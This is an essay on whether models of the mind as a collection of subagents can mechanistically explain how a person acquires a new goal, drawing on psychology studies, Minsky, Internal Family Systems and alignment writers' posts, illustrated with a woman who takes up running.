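# Humans as collections of subagents: can the human capacity to acquire new goals be modelled mechanistically?

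## What has to be explained when a person acquires a new goal?

Goal acquisition is the process by which a person comes to want something they did not want before. Psychologists study it as part of motivation and development, neuroscientists as a result of learning, and philosophers as a question about reasons and the will. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting artificial systems to pursue what people intend, also discuss it. Many of them describe the mind as a collection of subagents, parts that each have their own goals and beliefs. That description makes conflict between wants easy to understand, but it is much less clear whether it helps explain how new wants arise. Judging that requires some idea of what such an explanation would have to contain.

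Most of the argument can use one example, a woman who takes up running to lose weight. For the first few months she runs three times a week, checks the scale afterwards, and would gladly take a pill instead. Two years later she has lost the weight and wants to race. She plans her year around a half-marathon in October, turns down late dinners in September, and has started to eat more because she runs slowly when she is underfed. If a doctor told her now that running does nothing for weight, she would keep running. At some point in those two years she came to want something for its own sake that she had not wanted at the start.

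### Terms

A goal is a represented outcome that guides what a person does and against which she judges success. The review *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines goals in nearly the same way, as "representations of future states an agent is motivated to realize". A motive is broader. It is whatever moves a person towards an outcome or an action, whether or not she represents it as a goal. Hunger, for example, is a motive even before a person has thought about eating. A plan is an ordered set of steps towards a goal, such as a runner's hill repeats on Tuesday and long run on Sunday.

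People pursue a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. A subgoal is an instrumental goal that forms one step of a plan. The same outcome is often both a final and an instrumental goal. A runner may love racing and also be pleased that it helps control their weight.

Two further terms, innate reward and learned value, come from reinforcement learning, a family of theories about how animals and machines learn from the results of what they do. The learner is in some state, meaning the features of the environment that it is currently considering. It takes an action, the state changes, and it receives more or less reward. Over many rounds it learns to estimate how much reward to expect from each state or action. A result better than the estimate raises it, a worse one lowers it, and the change spreads back to whatever regularly came just before. For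 example, a dog that gets its dinner after the cupboard opens learns to come running when it hears the hinge creak. This process could not start unless some reward were built in. Innate reward is this built-in signal, set largely by the genes, which trains the rest of the brain. Examples are sweetness, warmth and the end of a pain. Learned value is the pull that a situation, action or thought has acquired because of what it has led to. Money is the textbook example, since people are not born wanting it.

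Reinforcement learning explains how value estimates change once rewards are defined. As Molinaro and Collins point out, it mostly takes goals as given, partly because experimenters usually give participants a goal at the start of a study. Psychologists coined the phrase "intrinsic reward" after watching monkeys work at puzzles for long stretches with no external reward. Reinforcement learning can easily include intrinsic rewards, but it does not explain where they come from. The review gives finishing a race as an example of an effortful activity that has little to do with immediate survival. Such activities are so varied that a separate reward for each is unlikely to have evolved.

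### Five requirements on a model

The runner's change has several parts that can occur separately, and a theory can explain some of them but not others.

1. The idea of the new goal has to arrive. Before she can want to race, racing has to occur to her as something that she, in particular, might do.
2. She has to select that idea over others. A cycling club was available, and so was stopping once she reached her target weight.
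3. The goal needs pull. She could sincerely judge that racing would be a fine thing to do and stay in bed.
4. It has to persist through sleep, a wet November and a calf injury, and also through the loss of the reason that got her running in the first place.
5. It has to reach some settlement with her older goals. Sundays used to belong to her parents. Even the wish to be thin has had to give ground, now that she eats for speed.

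Everyday failures show that these are separate. Someone reads about a race across the Arctic and understands what it would be to enter, but feels nothing, so they have the idea without the pull. A New Year's resolution often has everything except persistence. A man whose passion for sailing wrecks his marriage has acquired a goal in every sense but the last. The simplest form of reinforcement learning accounts well for pull and persistence, because learned value can outlast the occasion that created it. It accounts poorly for the idea, because such a learner can only raise the value it assigns to something it has already tried.

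Several other changes can look like a new final goal from outside. Suppose the runner enters a five-kilometre race in her third month because having a date on the calendar stops her skipping sessions. Racing is then a new subgoal, and she would drop it if she stopped caring about her weight. Or suppose she was fiercely competitive at school, gave up sport at sixteen and forgot how competitive she had been. Her first race may then have shown her a desire she had all along. Or she may always have wanted her colleagues' respect and has now discovered that they admire runners. In that case, only her beliefs about how to earn their respect have changed.

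The natural test is to ask whether she would still race if her colleagues lost interest in running. Even if she would, someone who thinks that final goals never change can always attribute her racing to an older, more general desire. In *Creating Complex Goals*, a post about how people and artificial agents might develop long-term goals, Muraven suggests that infants start with psychological needs such as closeness to a caregiver, autonomy, new stimulation and a feeling of competence. Racing could simply be the runner's latest way to feel competent. But learning Portuguese would also meet that need. If she would refuse to swap racing for Portuguese even with the same amount of competence guaranteed, then she values racing for more than the competence it brings. If she would accept the swap, the general need still doesn't explain why she races rather than learns Portuguese. Someone who believes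 in unchanging final goals therefore still has to explain how this particular pursuit came to mind, won out over other pursuits and lasted.

### What introspection can show

The runner is sure that she has changed, and her confidence is decent evidence that she has, particularly as she can check it against an old diary or a drawer of race numbers. Her explanation of the change, that she came to love running because she started getting good at it, deserves much less trust.

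The classic case against such stories is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argues that people have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They are aware of the results, but when asked for the causes, they infer plausible ones from a theory about what produces such results. Their report is accurate when the theory is right, but on this view introspection doesn't contribute to that accuracy.

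In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later reported that the hint had helped. When Maier showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, all of them credited the useless hint.

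The runner's story is what we would expect if this argument is right. It is plausible, any friend could have made it up for her, and she would probably tell it whether or not it was true.

Some of the evidence also bears on her first claim, that her wants changed at all. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed that they had written freely shifted towards the position in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one, so they had changed without noticing. This suggests that people overlook changes in what they think and want, which gives no particular reason to doubt someone who reports a change and has the race numbers to prove it.

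Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but found no research programme that continued its work. Their own experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, partly filled that gap. Philosophers have objected to the lesson that others drew from the stocking experiment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical readings misidentify what introspection is supposed to be directed at.

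The most substantial experimental reply is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, that differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reports. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A sample of 147 decision scientists, asked to guess the result for homes, had predicted 0.44. Participants did less well at naming the method they had used to combine the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it entirely right, against about 17 per cent by chance. Across the five studies of choosers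 and observers, with 1,144 participants in all, the choosers were also more accurate than observers who saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy. The observers could have drawn on the same general theories about people, so the choosers probably did have some inside knowledge.

This is good evidence against the sweeping version of Nisbett and Wilson's claim, but it does little to support the runner's story. The participants knew in advance that they should attend to how they were choosing, and they reported on it straight afterwards, whereas she is looking back over two years. More importantly, they reported how much a good kitchen mattered to them, and nobody asked how they had come to care about kitchens. By analogy, the runner can probably say fairly accurately how much an October race matters to her compared with a weekend with her parents. But Morris and colleagues did not test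 whether people can tell what made something matter to them.

### How much life goals change

Long-term studies offer a check that does not depend on memory. The longest one considered here began in 1992, when 508 first-year students at the University of California, Berkeley, with an average age of 18.6, rated the importance of 23 to 25 life goals. *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals* (Atherton et al., 2020) compares those ratings with the ones that 251 of the same people gave at an average age of 40.8.

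The average correlation between the first ratings and the last was 0.49. It was lowest for economic goals, such as wealth and a successful career, at 0.36, and highest for religious goals, at 0.63. These figures describe rank order, meaning whether the people who cared most about a goal at 18 were still the ones who cared most at 40. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, a correlation of 0.49 means that about two in three of those in the top half at 18 were still there at 40, compared with one in two by chance. The correlations already allow for measurement error, so careless answers alone don't explain the changes in rank. Rank order also changed faster early on, with an average correlation of 0.63 over the four years of college and 0.55 over the next eighteen years.

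Average importance fell slightly in all seven areas of life on the list, from 0.08 of a standard deviation for helping others to 0.40 for political goals. In *Life goal development, educational attainment, and occupational outcomes*, Sutu, Hoff and colleagues (2024) followed two representative samples of Icelandic adolescents, of 485 and 1,339 people, for twelve years. They similarly found that rank order was relatively stable and that most goals lost importance, except family and community goals.

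Neither study could have detected the runner's new goal, because both gave people a fixed list of goals to rate. *Personal Goals During Emerging Adulthood* (Salmela-Aro, Aunola and Nurmi, 2007) comes closer, because its 297 university students reported their own personal projects, five times over ten years. Projects to do with education, friends and travel gave way to ones about work, family and health. But much of this change followed graduation, first jobs and marriage, and a project such as "find a flat near the office" may be a new means to a very old end. The data show that what people pursue changes a good deal between eighteen and forty, but that a recognisable part of it stays the same, so a model in which wants change freely would fit about as badly as one in which they never change. The data cannot show how many of the new pursuits are final goals.

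### Mechanism and the homunculus

A mechanistic model produces a behaviour through the interactions of its parts, none of which has the ability that the model is meant to explain. A clock is mechanistic in this sense because none of its gears can tell the time.

We can't explain how the runner acquired her new goal by giving a subagent the same ability to acquire goals. Suppose that, once she had lost the weight, an Achiever inside her saw that running offered a fresh challenge, decided that racing was worth wanting, and persuaded the rest of her. She might well agree with this account, but the Achiever can spot a possibility, judge it and adopt it as a goal, which is the ability we set out to explain. Either the Achiever's own wish to race comes from a smaller Achiever inside it, or that wish is left unexplained. Philosophers call such a figure a homunculus, Latin for "little man". A homunculus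 is a part of a model that tacitly has the full ability the model was supposed to account for.

A model can safely include any number of parts that cannot themselves acquire a goal, such as one that only stores how each run ended or one that raises alertness when a rival's footsteps get closer. Problems usually arise when a theory says that a component "decides", "finds meaningful" or "identifies with" something, because that component may be a little man who could itself acquire goals.

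A circular explanation has the same fault, though less obviously. Goals partly determine what counts as a reward. Molinaro and Collins cite evidence, for example, that runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the target time they set beforehand. Molinaro and Collins also propose that people choose goals according to the value they expect from them. If goals and rewards each determine the other, neither explains how the loop began. They acknowledge that the theory "can become somewhat circular", and suggest that the loop may even help to explain habits and addiction. It could well explain how a passion for racing sustains itself, but a first goal still has to come from outside the loop.

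The obvious outside source is whatever a person is born with, which is not much like an adult's ambitions. *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, an essay by an alignment writer, lists aversion to pain and extreme temperatures, hunger, emotions, reflexes, and a newborn's preference for looking at faces. It says adult values are "for the most part acquired or at least unfolded". Muraven likewise observes that nobody is born wanting a Ph.D. or followers on Instagram. This matters to alignment writers because an artificial system that serves a person's present wants will serve her badly once she has acquired more. Some of them also hope to build agents that develop goals much as children do. Muraven thinks this could keep such agents responsive to human approval, but grants that the results would be hard to predict.

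This is why a fixed list of goals fails as a model of a person. A weighted list of the runner's goals in her first month would predict her behaviour quite well for a while. But it would also wrongly predict that she would ease off when she reached her target weight and would never eat more in order to run faster. One can add "racing" to the list, but only after watching her race, and the list will be wrong again when she takes up coaching. A list covering every goal that anyone might ever have would not help either, because genes that took shape long before half-marathons existed cannot have contained an entry for them.

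A model can assume a fixed starting point as long as it can derive the new goals from it. It has to explain how a woman came to plan her year around October, given her innate rewards, her body, the people she happened to run with and how her early runs went. It should also help explain why her sister, who ran the same miles and reached the same weight, stopped running.

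## What is a subagent, and does invoking one explain anything?

The runner might say that on Sundays one part of her wants the long run and another part wants lunch with her parents. Writers on subagents take this way of talking seriously, but they differ widely on how much of a mind a part needs to count as a subagent. Whether subagents can explain a new goal depends largely on how much of a mind they are assumed to have.

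### Minsky, family therapy and alignment

The best-known source of the idea is Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes the mind as built from parts called agents. *Minsky's Society of Mind*, an entry in Closer to Truth's online guide to theories of consciousness, calls them "simple mindless elements". In the book's section *Exploitation*, an agent called Thirst has the information that water comes in cups but cannot find a cup or reach for one. Only the agents Find and Get can do that, so Thirst has to activate them without any information about how they work.

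Minsky's most quoted example is about staying awake. In a later retelling, *Emotional Exploitation*, he was working on a technical theory and starting to nod off when he found himself imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to develop the same technique. A moment of anger kept him awake, and he carried on. Challenger was really a close friend in a different field, but they had recently argued, so he was a good person to be angry with. On Minsky's account, Work was attending to one of his main goals, Sleep tried to take over, and the fantasy aroused Anger, which disrupted Sleep. MIT Media Lab's slides on *Society of Mind* (2015) add that a direct route from Work to Sleep would be dangerous, presumably because a person whose ambitions could switch off tiredness might work until they collapsed.

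This is a good account of how one motive can beat another, but it involves no new goal, because Minsky wanted to finish his theory both before and after the fantasy. It also doesn't explain how his mind picked, out of everyone he knew, the man whose imagined success would annoy him that week. If Work picked him, it understood Minsky's friendships well and was hardly mindless. Minsky thought such parts "learn to exploit one another, albeit without understanding one another". Perhaps thoughts of rivals had happened to keep him awake before, and Work had learned to use them. In that case, most of the explanation comes from the learning.

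Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed from his work with clients, also divides the mind into parts, which have three roles. Exiles hold memories of painful events that the person could not cope with at the time. Managers arrange the person's life so that the exiles never surface. Firefighters numb the pain or distract from it when an exile does surface. In an example from Kaj Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), an exile holds the memory of romantic rejection, a manager stops the person from asking anyone out, and a firefighter makes them drink after being turned down. The therapy also assumes that beneath the parts there is a calm and curious Self that can talk to them and persuade them to take on healthier roles.

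These parts can be much like people. *What Is Going On In IFS?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a client who looks inside for whatever is sabotaging their relationship and finds a snake called Sabby. According to the therapy, the client discovers Sabby's thoughts rather than inventing them, and Sabby can refuse a bargain. Sotala's own parts are less like people and more like bodily sensations and "shards of desire".

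Sotala brought these ideas together for readers interested in rationality and AI alignment. The *Sequence introduction* (2019) to Sotala's series of posts says that treating a human as a single agent with beliefs and goals is a "leaky abstraction". Programmers use the phrase for a simplification that hides the details of a system until the system does something that only the details explain. Procrastination is an obvious example. A student wants to finish her thesis and believes that writing today would help, but reorganises her bookshelves instead. Her behaviour makes much more sense if we treat her as several parts that disagree about what to do than if we treat her as a single agent.

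Sotala also suggests conditions under which a person will switch to a better way of doing things. The mind as a whole has to find it probable enough that the new behaviour is better, no heavily weighted subagent can be blocking it, and the person needs enough slack in their life to consider it. These conditions might explain why the runner finally moved her training to the mornings, but "better" here means better for goals she already has.

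### The global workspace

The parts of a mind need some way to affect one another if they are to compete or cooperate. Sotala takes a mechanism for this from global workspace theory, which proposes that the brain has a shared channel, the global workspace, that holds one content at a time and makes it available to many systems. What is in the workspace is roughly what the person is conscious of. In an early statement of the theory, Bernard Baars (1988, quoted in Dennett 2001) attributed consciousness to a "distributed society of specialists" with a shared working memory that can broadcast to the whole system.

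Sotala's simplified version includes an imaginary robot that grows its own subagents. In this version, each subagent submits items to the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast. Subagents that submit the same item are voting for it. At each step the system draws one item at random, with each item's chance proportional to its votes. If an intention stays in the workspace for several steps, the motor system carries it out.

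Suppose that under this rule, the intention to run has six votes out of ten on a dark morning and has to win three draws in a row. Its chance of winning any given three draws is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. With nine votes out of ten, the chance is 73 per cent. A minority can therefore delay an action for a long time without proposing an alternative, which fairly describes lying in bed while meaning to get up.

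The subagents observe only what appears in the workspace, not one another. Sotala adds a subagent that composes a story of what the person has done. It can't observe which subagent produced which action either, so it may describe a single self with sensible reasons. If a manager keeps an unwelcome plan out of the workspace by voting for anything else, the story may be that the person is forgetful. This design fits Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people infer the causes of their choices, but many other designs would fit it too.

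The workspace helps explain how one idea wins out over another, but it does much less to explain where an idea comes from, because it can only hold what some subagent has submitted. The runner, for example, could not want to race until something had submitted the idea of racing.

### How small can a subagent be?

On the weakest definition, a subagent need not do anything. Sotala's wiki entry on the term allows that subagents may be sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. On this reading, the runner has one decision-maker, which uses her beliefs about fitness on Tuesday and her beliefs about family on Sunday.

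Sotala has also used a more technical definition, in which an agent has values, a model of the world and a way of searching for actions, though each can be trivial. A fixed table that pairs situations with actions is enough, so a thermostat is literally an agent, and so is a habit such as putting on running shoes when the alarm goes off on a Tuesday.

Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. Kulveit, an alignment researcher, guesses that many motives come from subprograms that each track one variable. A subprogram predicts a desirable value for its variable and signals an error when the actual value differs, which creates a need to act. The variable can be simple, like hunger, or take a great deal of computation to track, like social status. Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency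 with Jan Kulveit* (2024) uses the example of body temperature. Evolution has fixed the prediction, so a person who is getting cold cannot revise it and has to warm up. Over time they also learn to expect to be wearing a sweater in cold weather, and Kulveit says that this expectation "basically becomes something like a goal". This account of one small kind of subagent therefore suggests how learning might add to a person's goals.

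Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within a larger agent. A loose standard of consistency allows clusters as large as an ideology, while a strict one allows only small clusters, perhaps no more than what the runner believes and wants about one pair of shoes. Ngo's wider theory is about the coalitions that such parts form. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports a tougher condition that Ngo suggested in conversation: a subagent must respond strategically to its place in the wider world. Sabby would meet this condition, unlike a thermostat.

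Kulveit later proposed a more practical criterion in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), based on Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. If this helps us predict an ant colony but not a crowd in a shopping mall, we can call the colony an agent and not the crowd. This is a sensible way to decide which things to call agents, but it tests only whether the description is useful to an observer, so it doesn't show what goes on inside a part that passes.

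People almost certainly contain subagents if even a thermostat counts as one, but then we learn very little from saying so. Requiring a subagent to be more like Sabby makes the claim much bolder, but such a subagent may well already have the ability we want to explain. Kulveit raised both problems in 2018, complaining that psychologists' subagents are often nearly complete people, while many of Minsky's are about as complex as a logic gate.

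### A simulation with no learning

A commenter on Sotala's post says that attempts to code Minsky's society of mind never worked out. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* (2019) describes a more modest program, in which a dot moves around a plane. The dot cannot learn and starts with no goals. The programmer then gives it several "goal-like subagents", each with one preference, such as reaching a green circle or staying away from a red one. When the dot reaches a green circle, the subagent for that circle stops pulling it there for a while, and then the pull gradually returns.

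At every step the program generates ten random moves of the same length. Each subagent scores every move by its expected valence, meaning how good or bad the result would be by that subagent's one preference. The dot makes the move with the highest single score. Suppose two subagents give one move a 5 and a 1, and both give another move a 4. The dot makes the first move, although the second has the larger total. When the programmer added up the scores instead, the dot moved to a spot where the preferences balanced and stayed there.

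Some of the results look like human behaviour. With three green circles and a mild aversion to a red one, the dot travels round the green circles, occasionally doubling back. If the aversion is strong enough, the dot never again reaches the green circle near the red one, although that circle still attracts it. The programmer compares this to the way a trivial inconvenience can put someone off a task. In another version the dot carries a weakly attractive object, as people carry smartphones, and it starts to zigzag and return to goals it has only just reached. Two dots that are modestly attracted to each other and share one target look like friends having a pleasant afternoon. Letting a dot look two steps ahead made no clear difference.

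The programmer also tried adding a powerful fourth goal in the top right of the plane, and the dot neglected the three it had been visiting regularly, much as the runner neglected dinners and Sundays. But the dot had the new goal because the programmer typed it in, not because of anything that had happened to the dot.

According to the write-up, people "spontaneously generate new goals", and restlessness may help them discover some. Restlessness only makes the dot swerve more, because nothing in the program can turn a place it visits into a new goal, however often it goes there. One experiment came a little closer. The programmer added goals at random and looked for one that would minimise the dot's "suffering", defined as the total valence of the goals it was ignoring at any moment. The most stable solution was an overwhelming terror that drove the dot away from its other goals until they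 were so distant that they hardly pulled on it. But the dot had no part in choosing this goal, since the programmer set the criterion and the search ran outside the dot.

One limitation noted in the write-up is that the dot cannot be wrong about how good something will be, so it can never be pleasantly surprised. The programmer suggests letting subagents create new targets and lend them some of their own valence, so that "being strong and healthy" might give rise to "working out today". This would be a good way to produce subgoals. But on the face of it, the new target should lose its pull when the subagent withdraws that valence, whereas the runner still wanted to run after she had lost the weight.

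It is not clear that the dot has subagents. Sotala accepted that one could equally call it a single agent with several goals, since the supposed subagents only report and a central rule chooses. Sotala defended the subagent description by comparing the dot to a parliament, which can count as one agent, although anyone who wants to predict its votes needs to know about the members and their deals. But the members matter because they respond to one another, which the dot's subagents don't do. The dot has a fixed list of goals and a rule for choosing between them, and it would follow exactly the same path if the programmer renamed its subagents "goals".

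### Models or agents?

The sharpest objection to Sotala's project came from someone who helps clients change unwanted patterns of behaviour. Commenting on the post about Internal Family Systems, this critic argued that dividing people into lots of "mini-people" does not reduce them to anything simpler. Sotala replied that the post had been written carefully to avoid mini-people. Its subagents, Sotala said, were more like simple reinforcement learners, which try to prevent or achieve something by sending items to consciousness and learn from their successes. The critic then proposed replacing the word "agent" with "thing". The description would still refer to things that try to prevent or achieve something, without explaining the trying.

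The critic offered an account without parts. Some experiences are so painful that people will not risk having them again, and relief then reinforces whatever keeps the pain away, whether that is denial, distraction or a long-term plan to become too perfect for anyone to reject. This covers the exile, the firefighter and the manager. The critic thought it also needed fewer entities. If someone has five sore points and three ways of protecting them, a separate part for every combination makes fifteen parts, whereas three general mechanisms and five learned triggers make eight items.

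Sotala countered that the therapy makes predictions that a short summary leaves out. For example, it predicts that firefighters and managers tend to become enemies, because firefighters will do almost anything to stop pain, even if it means losing social standing, and managers dread that kind of loss of control. The critic saw only ordinary reinforcement in this, because immediate relief influences behaviour more than later harm does. Both accounts seem to fit a person who promises in the morning not to drink and then drinks that evening, so it is hard to see how this pattern could decide between them.

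Sotala then asked about emotional schemas, as described in *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* by the psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley. They seemed to Sotala to be basically the same as parts, but the critic disagreed. A schema is a model of how the world works. It produces predictions and evaluations that other systems in the brain act on, but it doesn't pursue anything itself. The distinction also affects how a person might change, since one can correct a model, but an agent may have to change itself.

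Suppose the runner has a schema from school that if she races, she will come last and everyone will laugh. That schema could keep her from racing for twenty years without any part of her trying to protect her. One enjoyable race in which she finished mid-field might be enough to correct it.

Sotala saw no deep distinction between agents and rules. One can describe a thermostat as a set of rules or as an agent that tries to maintain a temperature, with the same predictions. People just find agents easier to reason about. Another participant had seen this at rationality workshops, where people who thought of their procrastination as stupidity sometimes tried treating it as a part with its own reasons, and realised that they hated their jobs. The critic had never denied that parts could be a useful metaphor in therapy, but objected that they make a poor reductive explanation.

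The critic seems to be right on the narrow question of explanation. If the rules and the agents predict the same behaviour, the rules explain it and talk of agents is a convenience, though it can be a considerable one when parts adapt to one another's effects. In one of Sotala's examples, a subagent that only wants to prevent burns learns to vote for baking cookies, because another subagent already votes for that and together they can outvote a third that wants to touch the stove. "They formed an alliance" summarises this quickly and accurately, and anyone who doubts it can be given the longer explanation, that votes followed by fewer burns became more frequent.

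The thread also briefly discussed how people come to want something new. Sotala described waking up with an urge to continue a computer game, although there was no longer any pain to escape from, and suggested that a part had got stuck in the "on" position. The critic attributed the urge to the game having relieved pain so often that it had become rewarding in itself. Sotala's suggestion only describes the urge persisting, while the critic's explanation gives a possible origin for it and doesn't need a part that wants anything.

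### When a homunculus is harmless

Philosophers had dealt with a similar objection long before. Dennett defended the use of homunculi as long as they get simpler at each step and the last ones are so simple that they obviously need no little man inside (*multiple drafts*, Conscious Entities). William Lycan took a similar approach to consciousness, in which a person's mental states are made up of simpler "sub-agents" that represent and monitor other states (summarised in *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism*, Closer to Truth). Figdor (2018), in *The fallacy of the homuncular fallacy*, calls this strategy a leading naturalistic framework for explaining the mind. It succeeds when it has "discharged" the mind, leaving only capacities with no intelligence at all.

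Minsky's agent Builder shows how this can work. Builder builds towers of toy blocks by activating other agents that find a block, grasp it or put it down. None of these other agents can build a tower, so the explanation doesn't rely on a smaller builder inside Builder.

However, the parts have to be simpler in the right way. A subagent could lack language, eyesight and any memory of childhood, but if it could still acquire new goals, it would have the same fault as the Achiever who decided that racing was worth wanting. *Notes on Compositional Agency* describes the biologist Michael Levin's view that agency comes in degrees and that every system consists of parts with only slightly less of it. If a person scored 100 and each level down scored one point less, the parts with no agency would be a hundred levels down. An explanation can have that many levels, but the ability to acquire goals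 has to disappear at one of them, and the explanation has to show how parts without that ability form a system that has it.

Dennett later admitted to a serious mistake about homunculi, and Gesell and De Brigard (2018) suggest that the revision in his 2017 book may matter more than he recognised. He had come to see neurons less as obedient clerks than as competitors with their own interests. This changes his account of the lowest level, but a neuron that competes to stay alive still can't adopt a goal such as taking up running. Figdor goes further and denies that it is a fallacy to credit a part with the same capacity as the whole. Perhaps some parts of the brain do have such capacities, but if a part could acquire goals, we would still need to explain how.

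Subagents can therefore help to explain how a person acquires a new goal, as long as no subagent already has the ability to acquire new goals. Any mechanistic model of that ability must meet the same requirement. The new goal must also result from running the model, without a programmer adding it. Anyone who calls the parts subagents, rather than several goals of one system, should also be able to name a prediction that follows from the subagent description but not from the single-system description.

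In the runner's case, such a model could start with a circuit that tracks her temperature, a habit of going out on Tuesdays, a schema that predicts laughter, and a lot of hunger. The model has to show how she came to want to race in October when none of these parts includes that goal.

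## How could a mind gain a new subagent?

Most writing on subagents starts by assuming they already exist. The most detailed attempt to show how they could form is the robot in Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*. The robot starts with a few sensors, a planner and an ability to learn, and develops parts much like the exiles, managers and firefighters of Internal Family Systems therapy. Sotala presents it as a toy model to show that ordinary machine learning could produce such parts, and admits that the therapy has very little peer-reviewed evidence behind it.

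To see how the robot's rules would work in a person, suppose the runner came last in a cross-country race when she was eleven, and the whole school laughed.

### Learning what to avoid

The robot has built-in sensors for damage and low battery, which send a distress signal into the global workspace when they detect trouble. Above a certain level of distress, the robot treats the situation as a catastrophe. It drops what it was doing to escape, and it stores the situation and what led up to it in a separate memory. Sotala borrowed the idea of a separate memory from Lipton and colleagues (2016), who wanted to stop artificial learners from forgetting their disasters and repeating them. In the girl's case, the distress would be shame, and the memory might hold the mud, the last bend and the paper number on her vest.

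The robot then replays the memory to train a fear model, which estimates how likely the present situation is to end in another catastrophe. The simplest fear model links things that occurred together. Sotala's example is a notorious experiment in which a researcher made a frightening noise behind a baby, Little Albert, whenever the baby saw a laboratory rat. Albert soon feared the rat, and then furry things in general. Once trained, the fear model itself causes distress, in response to imagined scenes as well as real ones. The girl would feel sick at the sight of a race number, and slightly sick when a teacher asked who wanted to be in the team.

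Fear that begins on the start line leaves little time to avoid the race. The robot therefore gives each fear model a manager, a program that learns which situations tend to set off the fear and blocks actions that lead to them. The girl's manager might learn that races happen on sports day, and that children who forget their kit spend it in the library. The robot also acquires a firefighter, which learns what ends the fear once it has begun. The girl's firefighter might learn to make her clown around at the back of the field, so that nobody thinks she is trying.

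Both programs learn from the fear, which doesn't always match the danger. Thinking about a race is safe but sets off the fear model, so a manager may learn to block the thought. Twenty years later, the runner might not think of racing at all, and if asked, she would say she isn't competitive.

Even if the thought gets through, the manager can still outvote it. Suppose a friend suggests that she enter a race, and the intention to enter, like the intention to run on a dark morning, has 6 of the 10 votes and must win three draws in a row. Its chance of winning any given three is again 0.216. If a manager then adds 10 votes for anything else, such as checking her email, the intention has 6 votes out of 20. Its chance at each draw falls to 0.3, and its chance of winning any given three falls to 0.027. The average wait for three wins in a row rises from about 9 draws to about 51, so she may well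 not decide to enter until after entries have closed.

The arithmetic would work equally well for a new part that voted for racing. Ten extra votes in favour would give the intention 16 votes out of 20, and a chance of 0.8 cubed, or 0.512. But the robot's rules don't let it grow such a part. The robot grows a manager after something has gone badly wrong, and the manager learns only how to keep that from happening again.

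Within those limits, the robot is a proper mechanistic model. Sotala built in the rule that every fear model gets a manager, but what the manager blocks depends on the robot's experiences. Neither program has a general ability to acquire goals. None of the runner's original parts dreaded race numbers, and the model shows how she acquired that dread.

### Protectors on top of protectors

A manager can solve one problem by causing another. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) describes Eric, who grows up in a home where it is unsafe to disagree with anyone. He develops a protector (Sotala's term for both managers and firefighters) that makes him say yes to every request. As an adult, he says yes so often that he has no time for himself. He would do better to refuse sometimes, but the planner that could work this out has few votes and no access to what the protector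 is guarding against. So he develops a second protector, which keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. Too many requests still reach him, so he develops a third, which makes him exhausted and depressed. He still promises to help but then apologises for being too ill, and people learn not to ask him for anything important.

The third step is doubtful if taken literally. Some part of Eric would have to foresee that depression excuses a person from their promises, and such a part would be much cleverer than a fear of saying no. *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), a later post in which Sotala takes a more modest view of parts, suggests a simpler mechanism. It describes a client with a "confuser", a part that muddles them whenever they think about something unpleasant. On Sotala's reading, the client once happened to become confused while feeling uncomfortable,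 the discomfort went away, and a learning process then made the confusion more likely the next time.

Eric's exhaustion could have a similar history. Overwork would have tired him anyway. The first time he was too tired to help, people may have left him alone, and the relief would have made tiredness a more likely response to the next request. His protectors look like a strategy because relief reinforced them, without any planning. Sotala adds that a stored pattern may include a partial snapshot of the brain's state when the person first learned it, which might be why some people experience a part as being six years old.

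Avoidance of this kind can look very like ambition. If the runner has a manager that dreads being the slow one, it might vote for every training session between now and October. We could tell the difference if the fear went away. Sotala thinks a protector relaxes when the mind re-examines the original memory and finds the situation is no longer dangerous. A runner who had trained only out of dread should then train less, while one who wanted to race should find it easier.

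### How a habit comes to bid for itself

The runner's Tuesday run did not come from a catastrophe. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* discusses this sort of change in terms of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. In a model by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave, many brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against an action. The leading bid triggers signals that go back and inhibit the rival systems until one action is clearly ahead. In Sotala's example, a diner's hunger inhibits the threat system until two velociraptors come through the restaurant window.

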